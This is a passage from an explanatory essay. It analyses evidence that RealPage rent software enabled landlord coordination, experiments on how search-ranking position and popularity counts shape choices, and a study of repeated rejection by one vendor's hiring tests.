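The data do not include landlords' costs, so the test derives them from rents. Given how tenants respond to rents, each theory implies a markup, the gap between the rent and the cost of letting one more flat. Subtracting this markup from the actual rent gives the theory's implied cost. If a similar building opens nearby, a landlord has to accept a smaller markup, but repairs to the landlord's own building don't get any cheaper. If a theory gets the markup wrong, its implied costs will therefore appear to change with the competition. The test favours the theory whose implied costs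 change less in this way.

A positive result favours joint profit maximisation, and the result is statistically significant if it is above 1.96:

| Landlords tested for coordination | Years | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| YieldStar users with each other | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| LRO users with each other | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| All users of the merged company's programs | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| YieldStar users with LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

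The test finds evidence of coordination among users of the same program, but no significant evidence of it between users of different programs. (The paper's text gives slightly higher values for the first two results, 2.93 and 2.67.) Users of both programs tend to be large companies with newer and more luxurious buildings. If the test were only detecting a trait of such landlords, or an error in the demand estimates, we would expect signs of coordination between the two groups as well. The evidence instead depends on whether landlords use the same program, which makes it more likely that the software is responsible.

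Some of the coordination may have come from people at competing landlords talking to each other, and the test cannot separate this from the effect of the software. RealPage held separate meetings for YieldStar and LRO users, and the complaint alleges that landlords discussed sensitive information at such meetings. It also describes executives at competing landlords emailing each other about how much they were raising rents.

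The evidence against coordination between the two programs is also weaker than it appears from the 0.46 figure, which is for full coordination. When Calder-Wang and Kim tested for slight coordination, the result was 1.92, just short of significance. The whole test also depends on competition being unrelated to costs. That assumption could fail if a building boom brought in new competitors and made repairs more expensive.

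### Estimates of $25, $53 and $70 a month

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each flat priced with the software in 2019, or about 1.4% of the rent. Their slides for a conference that month put the figure at $53. The lower estimate assumes that users coordinated only with others on the same program, YieldStar or LRO. The higher one assumes that, after RealPage bought LRO, users of all the merged company's programs coordinated with each other, which would leave tenants fewer competing buildings to move to. A table in the paper gives both figures and labels the higher one hypothetical, but the slides don't state the assumption.

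The lower figure has better support. RealPage says that LRO and YieldStar had no access to each other's databases, and the test did not significantly favour full coordination among all users after the purchase. But RealPage planned to retire both programs by the end of 2024. If their users moved to AIRM and kept coordinating, the higher figure might have become more accurate.

An increase of $25 a month across 4.2 million flats comes to about $1.26 billion a year. The paper says $1.5 billion, which seems to be a mistake. At $53 a month, the total would be about $2.7 billion. Both totals leave out any increase by landlords who do not use the software but can charge more when their competitors do.

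In December 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination cost tenants in buildings using the software $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The $70 figure is nearly three times the $25 estimate, and the two are directly comparable because both treat users of LRO and users of the other programs as separate groups. The Council used newer rent data, but it had only averages for whole metropolitan areas and approximated how tenants respond to prices. It also assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, so its estimate is not independent evidence that they did.

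### How rents could rise without an agreement

RealPage (2024) called the allegations against it false and misleading and said its software makes the rental market healthier and more efficient. Calder-Wang and Kim's results partly support the efficiency claim. They estimate that landlords without the software set markups about 49% above the most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. In the recession, the software lowered rents and helped fill flats that might otherwise have stood empty. In the recovery, correcting the low markups raised rents, even without coordination. In Seattle, the software on balance lowered its users' rents in 2009 and raised them in 2019, when many more buildings used it.

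Some economists doubt that software like this would lead landlords to coordinate prices. Joseph Harrington argued in 2022 that a supplier should want to recommend competitive prices, because landlords might not buy a program that made them charge too much. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices become more profitable as more landlords join, which could help a supplier keep its customers. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker showed in a 2019 model that better forecasts can lower prices, because a firm that knows demand is about to be high has more to gain by undercutting the others. That argument is weaker if the firms take their prices from one program that discourages undercutting.

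Calder-Wang and Kim did not detect an act of coordination, and they write in their slides that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". They had no access to the software's code, and they list several ways it could have produced such rents. For example, someone might have programmed it to maximise joint profits, or it might have learned that high rents are profitable.

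The cause might also be a statistical mistake. Rents and demand tend to rise together, so a program that doesn't allow for this will underestimate how many tenants a rent increase drives away. Each landlord who follows it will charge more than the rent that would earn them the most. As a group, though, they may earn more than if they had competed, because their competitors are making the same mistake. If so, a more accurate model would lower rents.

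If the software maximises joint profits, more accurate forecasts would not help tenants. In the example with 100 flats, the forecast that ten tenants would leave and two would move to the competitor was exactly right, but everyone who stayed paid $50 more.

### Settlements and bans

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage agreed to it without a trial or any admission. The company must stop using competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates rents, though it may still train its models on such data once they are at least a year old. The Justice Department also lists these terms:

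- RealPage's models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned competitors' prices.
- It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and may not discuss pricing strategies or trends based on nonpublic data at meetings about the software.
- A monitor appointed by the court will check that it complies.

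*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government defended the settlement in court in May against criticism from a group that wants stronger enforcement. In a July filing, the Justice Department (2026) referred to the judgment as "entered", which suggests that the court has approved it.

Calder-Wang and Kim's results give some reason to doubt that limits on nonpublic data will be enough. They found signs of coordination among LRO users too, although LRO relied mainly on competitor data that landlords entered themselves. They also estimated that, as more neighbouring buildings adopted the same program, rents rose more with LRO than with YieldStar. The terms on how the software limits price decreases may therefore matter as much as those on data.

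Tenants brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, puts the fund at $359,925,000 and notes that the defendants deny wrongdoing. The court approved the terms as fair without ruling on whether anyone had broken the law. Under the $25 estimate, the fund equals about three and a half months of the extra cost to tenants, while the claims cover seven years. Settlement amounts also reflect the risk of losing at trial, so the fund is a poor measure of the harm.

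Individual landlords have also settled government cases. In March 2026, a judge approved the Justice Department's agreement with Greystar, the largest US apartment manager (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (MLex, 2026) reports that the landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million.

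New York went further and became the first state to ban landlords from using price-fixing software, according to Feedbagel's *Justice Department sues RealPage over algorithm accused of enabling rent price-fixing*. Berkeley, California, also passed a ban, and RealPage sued to stop it, arguing that the city was banning lawful speech. A broadly written ban may also prevent landlords from using software to cut rents faster in a recession.

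An audit of the software's accuracy could miss the harm to tenants, but the court's monitor could repeat Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods. If rents still rise and occupancy still falls in buildings that use the software as more nearby buildings adopt it, the changes to the software have probably not ended the coordination.

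## Search and popularity rankings

A search engine ranks results rather than giving a single answer, as RealPage's software does when it gives a landlord a rent to charge. The ranking can still affect what people choose, because few people read a list to the end. The results at the top of a page get most of the clicks, but that could be because a good search engine puts the best results first. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers have to change the order and keep the results the same.

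### Google's results in reverse

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, ran an experiment of this kind with students at Cornell University. Each student used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, while a camera tracked their eyes. Software altered the results pages so that some students saw Google's own order, some saw the top two results swapped, and others saw the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed. The experiment produced usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students.

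Separate judges compared how relevant the results looked. The table combines the normal and swapped pages, and covers searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results:

| More relevant result, according to the judges | Clicked the first | Clicked the second | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 | 94% |
| Neither | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| The second | 15 | 9 | 63% |

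When the judges saw no difference between the two results, the first still got five times as many clicks. On the swapped pages, where Google's preferred result came second, the first result got 11 clicks and the second got 3, which suggests that students weren't just responding to a difference that Google had detected and the judges had missed. In an earlier round with Google's normal order, students looked at the top two results about equally often, so they had not simply overlooked the second one.

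Some students saw all ten results on a page in reverse order. The average click was at position 2.66 on normal pages and 4.03 on reversed pages. If students had ignored position and clicked the same results, reversing the page would have moved the average to 8.34. The actual shift was about a quarter of that. Students with reversed pages looked at more results but clicked less often, so they did notice that something was wrong.

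Much the same team, led by Bing Pan, concluded in the 2007 paper *In Google We Trust* that students trusted Google's order more than their own judgment. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany and found that they relied less on Google's order, as reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Google's first result got about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when moved to second, and about 50% when moved to the bottom of the page. Position affected where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had a greater effect on what they clicked.

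Most of the German students were studying library and information management or a related subject, so they may have been unusually good at searching. They also rated the results' relevance themselves after each search. A result that had just given them the answer would seem relevant, which could make relevance look more important than it was. In both experiments, half of the tasks were to find a particular web page, which is fairly easy to recognise anywhere on a list. Position probably matters more when people can't tell a good result by looking at it. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page, especially if they were looking for a piece of information.

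### Hotels in random order

People might click the top result because they trust the ranking or because looking further takes effort. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) tested the first explanation by showing people Covid-19 results in random order and asking how much they trusted the sources. It found no relationship between position and trust for accurate results. Data on hotel bookings also suggest that effort is the main reason.

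The travel site Expedia showed some of its customers hotels in random order. A good hotel was as likely to be at the bottom of the list as at the top, so any advantage of the higher places came from position. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, found that customers clicked more on hotels near the top, but that once they had clicked, a hotel's position had no effect on whether they booked it. Suppose 100 people click on the hotel in first place and 50 on the one in tenth, and 6% of those who click on either hotel book it. The first hotel gets six bookings and the tenth gets three, entirely because more people clicked on the first.

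Ursu estimated that, on average, the effort of looking one place further down the list was equivalent to paying $1.92, when the average room cost about $160 a night. Earlier studies without randomly ordered lists had estimated as much as $35. Expedia normally puts hotels that people like near the top, so researchers who study its normal lists can easily mistake a hotel's appeal for the effect of its position.

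Another test used the advertisements for unnamed, discounted hotels that Expedia often inserted at certain places in the list. Each advertisement pushed the hotels below it down one place without implying anything about their quality. Customers were less likely to click on a hotel that an advertisement had pushed down, which again suggests that rank affects clicks because looking further down the list takes effort.

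The data cover 166,036 searches from late 2012 to mid-2013, about a third of them with results in random order. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so people who looked at a random list and gave up are missing. Ursu acknowledges in an earlier dissertation on the same data that this may make searching look easier than it was. Searches that ended in a booking are also overrepresented, which distorts the total number of bookings but not the comparison between positions.

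Customers therefore still used their own judgment, but only on the hotels they looked at. The dissertation estimates that ordering hotels by what customers were likely to want would be worth an average of $28.69 to each customer, with at least 40% of this coming from less searching.

### Rankings and votes

A hotel's position on a list doesn't change the facts on its page. In a search about politics, though, position could matter even after a click, because the articles people read first may change how they judge the candidates.

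In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India to test whether the order of search results affects voters' preferences. Participants looked up candidates using search results whose order favoured one side or the other. They reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The bias could also be disguised so that people showed no awareness of it.

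They then worked out how close an election would have to be for such a bias to decide it. For example, suppose 10% of voters are undecided, 80% of those use a search engine, and a biased ranking turns an even split among them into 60–40. These voters make up 8% of the electorate, so the favoured candidate gains a lead of 1.6 percentage points (20% of 8%), which is enough to decide some elections.

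This calculation assumes that a shift measured in one session lasts until election day and that nothing offsets it. Undecided voters in a laboratory have little information beyond the search results, and they state a preference right after reading them. In most of the experiments, Americans were choosing between candidates in an Australian election. Voters in a real campaign also hear from both parties, the news and their friends. The last experiment came closer to these conditions by recruiting Indian voters during their country's 2014 election, but it still measured stated preferences, not votes. The experiments are good evidence that the order of articles can sway people who know little about the candidates, but weak evidence of how many votes that order would change in an election.

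### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Some rankings, such as bestseller lists and music charts, reflect only what other people have chosen. It is hard to know whether a hit song succeeded because of its quality or an early lead, because we see each song compete only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment, known as Music Lab, in which the same songs competed several times.

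In one experiment, 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors chose a song from a menu, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

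Salganik and colleagues ran this experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world both times. In the first experiment, songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, the worlds showed songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report the results below. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all.

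| | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads across the eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, where inequality was only 0.19 in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues also found that success was harder to predict in the worlds, since songs' shares of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Sorting the list by popularity appeared to increase the variation between worlds by about half, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

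Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by each song's popularity in the independent group, where nobody could follow anyone else. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds were also very similar in the two experiments (correlation 0.93). Averaging over several worlds therefore removes much of the luck, but this can't happen in a real market, which is only a single world.

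The experiment does not fully separate popularity from position. In the random grid, a high count could influence people only by showing what others had chosen. In the sorted list, the most popular song was also the easiest to reach, and the hotel results suggest that this alone would have brought it more listeners. The two experiments also had somewhat different visitors, about 36% of whom were female in the first and 74% in the second.

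Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Inequality in the two new worlds was about the same as before, but success seemed more predictable. The new participants played about seven songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier experiment, so good songs were less likely to go unheard. Their tastes also differed. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the new ones. Researchers have since repeated Music Lab with AI agents.

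Download counts gave each visitor useful information, but they became less informative as more people followed them. Whether a listener would like an obscure song is private information, and it never reached the chart if the listener didn't play the song. Salganik and Watts compare this to an information cascade, like the one among the house buyers in the first section.

### From rank to clicks and back to rank

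Schultheiß and colleagues note that search engines also use clicks to adjust their rankings, and Expedia's normal ranking took account of past clicks and bookings. This creates a feedback loop, because a high position attracts clicks and those clicks help keep the result in that position.

Suppose two web pages answer the same question, and a search engine ranks them by total clicks. Page B is better, but page A starts at the top. If people behave like the Cornell students, 625 of every 1,000 clicks go to A and 375 go to B. After 10,000 clicks, A is 2,500 ahead, and B will never catch up. If B had started at the top, it would have received about 944 of the first 1,000 clicks. The same pages and readers can therefore produce opposite rankings, depending on which page started at the top.

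The German students would have corrected the mistake, because Google's usual first result still got about 55% of their first clicks when it was placed second. Even if A got all the other clicks, B would gain 100 clicks on A with every 1,000 searches and make up a deficit of 500 after 5,000. Van de Rijt explains the general mechanism in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. If enough people choose the better option despite its lower popularity, their choices give others a reason to choose it too, until it becomes the more popular one. In the example, B has to get more than half of the clicks while it is in second place.

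A search engine can also correct for position. In the Cornell data, the first of two equally relevant results got 83% of the clicks. If result A gets only 63% when ranked above result B, that suggests B is more relevant, even though A gets more clicks. Joachims and colleagues tested a simpler rule, in which the search engine infers that the third result is more relevant than the second if someone skips the second and clicks the third. Eye tracking supports this, because people usually looked at the results just above the one they clicked. With Google's normal order, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy.

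A ranking rule that depends on users' willingness to skip results gives no information about pages that nobody sees. Showing some users results in random order, as Expedia did, gives every option a chance to be seen, but those users get a worse list.

### One search engine, many questions

Popular websites got far less traffic than a model of this rich-get-richer loop predicted, according to the 2006 paper *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias* by Santo Fortunato and three colleagues. The paper compared the traffic that websites received with the number of links pointing to them, a common measure of popularity at the time. In the model, people find pages through a search engine that favours popular ones, so the most linked sites should get a disproportionate share of visitors.

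Fortunato and colleagues attributed the difference to the variety of people's searches. A site that is popular overall may have nothing on a particular subject, so a specific search often leads to a page that few people would otherwise visit. Suppose 60% of people click the top result, whatever it is. If 1,000 people ask the same question, one page gets 600 clicks. Now suppose they rely on the ranking just as much but ask 50 different questions, with 20 people asking each. If a different page comes first for each question, each of those pages gets 12 clicks, and a large site whose pages come first for five of the questions gets 60.

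A shared source makes people's choices less alike when they ask it different questions. Mortgage lenders all use a credit score to answer the same question, so an error in the score misleads them all about the same applicants. When a search engine ranks a bad page first for one query, it affects only the people who make that query.

This protection has limits. People who ask the same question still see much the same list, and millions of people ask some questions at once, such as those about the candidates in an election. A search engine could also favour its owner's services or one political party across thousands of different queries, and variety in what people ask wouldn't prevent that. Fortunato and colleagues measured only how traffic was spread, not whether the pages people reached were accurate.

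### Summaries above the results

Google now places an AI-written summary above the links for many searches. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches that month produced a summary.

| Share of visits to a results page | With AI summary | Without AI summary |
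|---|---|---|
| User clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| User clicked a source link in the summary | 1% | – |
| User ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Users rarely opened the sources, perhaps because many wanted a simple fact that the summary gave correctly. The comparison overstates the effect of the summaries if Google tends to show them for searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. Summaries appeared much more often for long queries and for those phrased as questions. An experiment that hid the summaries from some users at random would show how much of the difference the summaries cause. The figures are more than a year and a half old, and both the summaries and people's habits may have changed since.

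People still ask Google different questions, so a mistake in one summary reaches only those who ask about that subject. But a summary gives people with the same question one answer as their reference point, whereas a list of ten links can lead them to different pages. If few of them open a source, few will notice when the summary has misreported it. Google also learns less from their behaviour, because people who are satisfied with a summary leave without clicking, whether it is right or wrong.

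## One vendor's hiring tests at 156 employers

When several employers buy hiring tests from one company, job applicants have less protection from flaws in the shared system than people who use the same search engine. Search engine users are partly protected because they ask different questions, whereas the tests all assess the same applicant. If the tests share a flaw, an applicant whom one employer wrongly turns down may be turned down by the others too. Researchers call it systemic rejection when someone is rejected for every position they apply for.

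For years this worry was theoretical, because companies that sell hiring tests rarely let outsiders see the results. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of one such company, pymetrics, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over their findings. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion.

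### How the test works

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. In one, they pop balloons, according to Smith's (2026) interview with the researchers in *Q&A*.

pymetrics trains its models separately for each client. It takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job there, adds the results of random people from its database, and fits a model that tells the two groups apart. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. The score therefore measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of current staff. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent evidence on whether it also predicts who will do the job well.

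Twelve of the games are the same for every employer, and pymetrics keeps the results for 330 days. If someone applies to another pymetrics client during that time, that client's model scores the old results. Two employers can therefore use different models but rely on the same half-hour or so of an applicant's play.

### How often people fail everywhere

Some people would fail everywhere by chance even if employers' decisions were unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared the results with the rate expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose three positions turn down 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants. If the decisions were independent, someone who applied for all three would fail everywhere with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%. If more than 12% of the people who apply for all three fail everywhere, the positions tend to turn down the same people.

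People who applied for several positions that used pymetrics were rejected from all of them more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% failed at all four. If half of the applicants for each position had been rejected independently, the figure would have been about 6%, and pymetrics rejected somewhat fewer than half, so the expected figure is even lower. Of those who applied for ten, 4% failed at all ten, compared with about 0.1% under the same assumption.

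The 4% figure that made headlines represents about 21 people, because only 522 applicants applied for exactly ten positions. About 84% applied only once. People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who applied ten times have probably failed more often than most applicants.

A simulation avoids both problems. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run its models on the applicants' stored game results. This produced outcomes for 939 people on 495 models, and each person passed at least 52 of them. But a recommendation for a job in another country or an unrelated field is of little use, so the researchers also looked at a narrower set for each person, averaging 145 models. It contained the models the person had actually faced and any others that shared at least one applicant with those.

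They then drew models at random from each person's set and calculated the share of people who failed all of them. If the results had been independent, this share would have fallen below 0.1% after ten applications, which is about the chance of a fair coin landing tails ten times in a row. In the simulation it took 25 applications, because failures were concentrated in the same people, and each further application from them was less likely than average to succeed.

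Most applicants would need far fewer than 25 applications. The figure is that high mainly because of a small group who do badly on most of the models. For example, one person passed only 52 of the 495 models. If they applied for 25 jobs, each using a different model chosen at random from the 495, they would have about a 6% chance of failing every time. They would need about 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%. About 16 such people among the 939 would be enough to keep the overall rate of failing every time at 0.1% after 25 applications.

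### Shared models, stored games or real differences?

The same people might fail repeatedly because employers share a model, because different models use the same game results, or because some applicants really are less suited to most of the jobs. Only the first two depend on employers using the same vendor.

Shared models probably explain little of why the same people tended to fail. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, but very few people applied to two employers with the same model. Positions within one company could also share a model, since the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. That may have inflated the rates for real applicants, because those rates count positions, not employers. But shared models cannot explain the simulation's result, because the simulation drew a different model each time and the same people still tended to fail.

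The stored game results could matter much more. Suppose someone normally fails 40% of models, but on one day in five they are tired, play badly and fail 80%. If they played the games separately for each of four applications, they would fail all four about 5% of the time. If all four employers used the results from one day, that would rise to about 10%. With stored results, a single bad day could shut them out for most of a year.

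Real differences between applicants could have the same effect without any shared test. Suppose half of all applicants fail one test in three and the other half fail two in three, and every employer runs its own independent test. Then 10.5% of people fail four tests in a row, while the baseline predicts 6.3%, because it applies the average failure rate to everyone. Either a shared test or differences between applicants could alone produce the 10% that Bommasani and colleagues found among people who applied for four positions.

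They tried to rule out the idea that all hiring looks like this by using an earlier experiment. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications from made-up people to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones got a call back. Bommasani and colleagues grouped these applications into "applicants" who had the same name and other details, such as age group and club memberships. These are some of their results:

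| Applications sent | Made-up applicants | Predicted to fail everywhere | Failed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The results fit the baseline, with no statistically significant difference across the whole range. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess of repeated failures may be distinctive of hiring through a single vendor.

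This comparison is much weaker than it looks. Kline and his colleagues designed the made-up applicants to be about equally appealing, so that any difference in callbacks would come from traits such as race. Even employers with identical tastes would have had little reason to keep rejecting the same applicants. Real applicants differ in skill and experience, so some would fail repeatedly even if each employer used a different test. A fair comparison would give the same real applicants tests from several vendors.

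Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that "there is no causal evidence in our paper". The pymetrics records might still allow a partial test, because they include the date of each application. If a person's results agree much less after they replay the games, single sessions account for a good part of the excess. If the results agree just as well, the models are measuring something lasting about the person, which may or may not matter for the job. An employer could find out whether it matters only by hiring some people the hiring test rejects.

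### A failed test and a lost job

The study also does not show who got the jobs, because Bommasani and colleagues did not see employers' final decisions. They treat a failed test as a rejection, which is reasonable when a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and nobody can read them all. But they cite research on hiring with fewer applications in which employers short-listed people from the bottom half of an algorithm's ranking 18–31% of the time. If employers ignored 18% of failed tests at random, someone who failed ten would have an 86% chance of reaching a human reviewer with at least one application.

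Passing is also far from a guarantee of being hired. pymetrics recommended 58% of applicants on average, which leaves about 1,400 people in the running for a position with 2,404 applications. The data support the claim that some people repeatedly failed the first stage at employers using this vendor. That is narrower than the claim in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for a general audience, that the tools "shut the same people out of jobs everywhere they apply".

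The findings on race depend less on how one interprets repeated failure. US regulators may investigate if a test passes one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. When pymetrics pooled its results across all positions, no racial group fell below the 80% level. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that Black applicants fell below it in 10.6% of positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Asian applicants fell below it in 5.3% of positions, which received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

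Pooling results across positions can hide such gaps, because a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs offsets one that disfavours it for finance jobs. If pass rates had been equal at the affected positions, about 40,000 more applications would have passed. These gaps would be a problem even if every employer used a different vendor, since each gap arises at a single position. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

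### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan argue that even if the shared tests do cause systemic rejection, this wouldn't leave more people out of work, because the number of jobs is roughly fixed, as in Peng and Garg's model. If firms hire in turn from a single ranking, the runner-up at the first firm is the top candidate at the second.

Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to exclude more groups than separate ones, although it is more dangerous if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. It seems more likely that one algorithm is biased against a minority than that all ninety are, but people can lose out under separate algorithms without coming last on any list. For example, if each firm has one job and a different first choice, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second gets nothing. A shared algorithm may also be easier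 to check for discrimination, because a single ranking determines who gets hired.

Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, bases the objection on who gets considered by a human, not on the number of jobs. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, she argues that people have a chance at a job only if they score well enough for a human to consider them. Those whom every algorithm screens out could reasonably reject the whole system, provided a cheap alternative would let more people through and not just exclude a different group of the same size.

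Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can give someone practice or encouragement, but think that being considered by a human is usually worth little to people who don't get the job.

The two sides are partly counting different things. Suppose four employers each have one job, and eight people apply for all of them. Each employer's test passes four people. If the tests are identical, the same four people pass everywhere and the other four never reach a human. If the tests are independent and everyone has an even chance of passing each one, an average of 7.5 of the eight people reach a human somewhere. Either way, four people end up without a job. A shared test can therefore reduce how many people get considered without changing how many get hired, because one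 person can be on several shortlists but can fill only one job. Hedden and Raghavan accept the same point about film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor.

Who gets considered can also affect who gets hired. An interviewer may notice something that the games missed, but only about people who reach the interview. When employers use separate tests, their interviewers learn about more people in total. Hedden and Raghavan leave this out because they study firms that hire entirely by algorithm, which they regard as the most extreme case of monoculture. They argue that if that case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too. That conclusion doesn't follow if human interviewers add information, because a shared first stage then limits which applicants they can learn about.

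### Lost information and too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously, both about information. One is that several independent judges together know more than a single judge, which is why a shared algorithm can lead to worse hires in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Hedden and Raghavan think this advantage is smaller in practice because separate judges make some of the same mistakes. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with a non-native accent. Competition should also limit the harm from a shared algorithm, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates the algorithm overlooks.

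The other objection is that a shared algorithm may explore too little, meaning that nobody tries unfamiliar candidates who might turn out to be good. Suppose the first few people hired from an excellent new training course happen to do badly. If employers share one record of results, they may all stop hiring from the course and never learn that they were wrong. If they keep separate records, some will probably have better luck and continue.

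Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating 1,000 people who chose between two options one after another, each picking the option with the better record so far. The results failed to reveal the better option more often when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups kept their own records. They also proved that this holds in general if the process runs long enough.

Hiring differs from this simulation because two firms can't hire the same person. Even if all the firms agree on the best candidate, only one can hire that person and the rest must go further down the list, so together they try more people. Hedden and Raghavan ran a second simulation with this limit, using 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms with separate information still made better hires and identified the best candidates more reliably, so the limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

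The way pymetrics trains its models could make exploration harder. The models give higher scores to applicants who resemble current staff, so the types of people an employer has rarely hired will tend to score low. If the employer follows the scores, its future staff will be much the same, and so will the next model's training data. This is a feedback loop like the one in search rankings. But employers have different staff, so their models won't necessarily all give low scores to the same people.

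### Averaging many judgments

A shared system can use an ensemble, which combines many separate evaluations into one score, for instance by averaging them. Hedden and Raghavan propose this and tested it in simulations with 1,000 candidates, where the errors in scores were about half as large as the real differences between people. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent scores. They did slightly worse when each used its own score, and clearly worse when they all used one score from a single evaluation.

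The average does best because every hiring decision draws on all the information, while decisions based on separate scores each use only part of it. In the simulation of repeated hiring, the average also led to much better hires than separate scores did, and it was about as good at revealing who the best candidates were.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that employers could build such a system in practice. Someone would have to collect the separate evaluations, and asking every hiring manager about every applicant might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Competing employers would also have to share what they know about applicants. Bommasani and colleagues warn that pooling data through one vendor could weaken competition for workers, a concern similar to the one about landlords who use RealPage.

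Averaging also removes only errors that differ between evaluations. If an applicant had a bad day at the games, averaging all of pymetrics's models would not correct for it, because every model uses the same results. An employer would need new evidence, such as a work sample or a second session. Even a very accurate ensemble would turn down the same people everywhere, so it would not answer Creel's objection.

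### Leaving some decisions to chance

Creel's preferred alternative is for employers to make some of their decisions at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) work out how to do this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They start from the philosopher John Broome's argument that if equally deserving people should have an equal chance at something scarce, then someone only slightly less deserving should still have some chance. Broome's solution is a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

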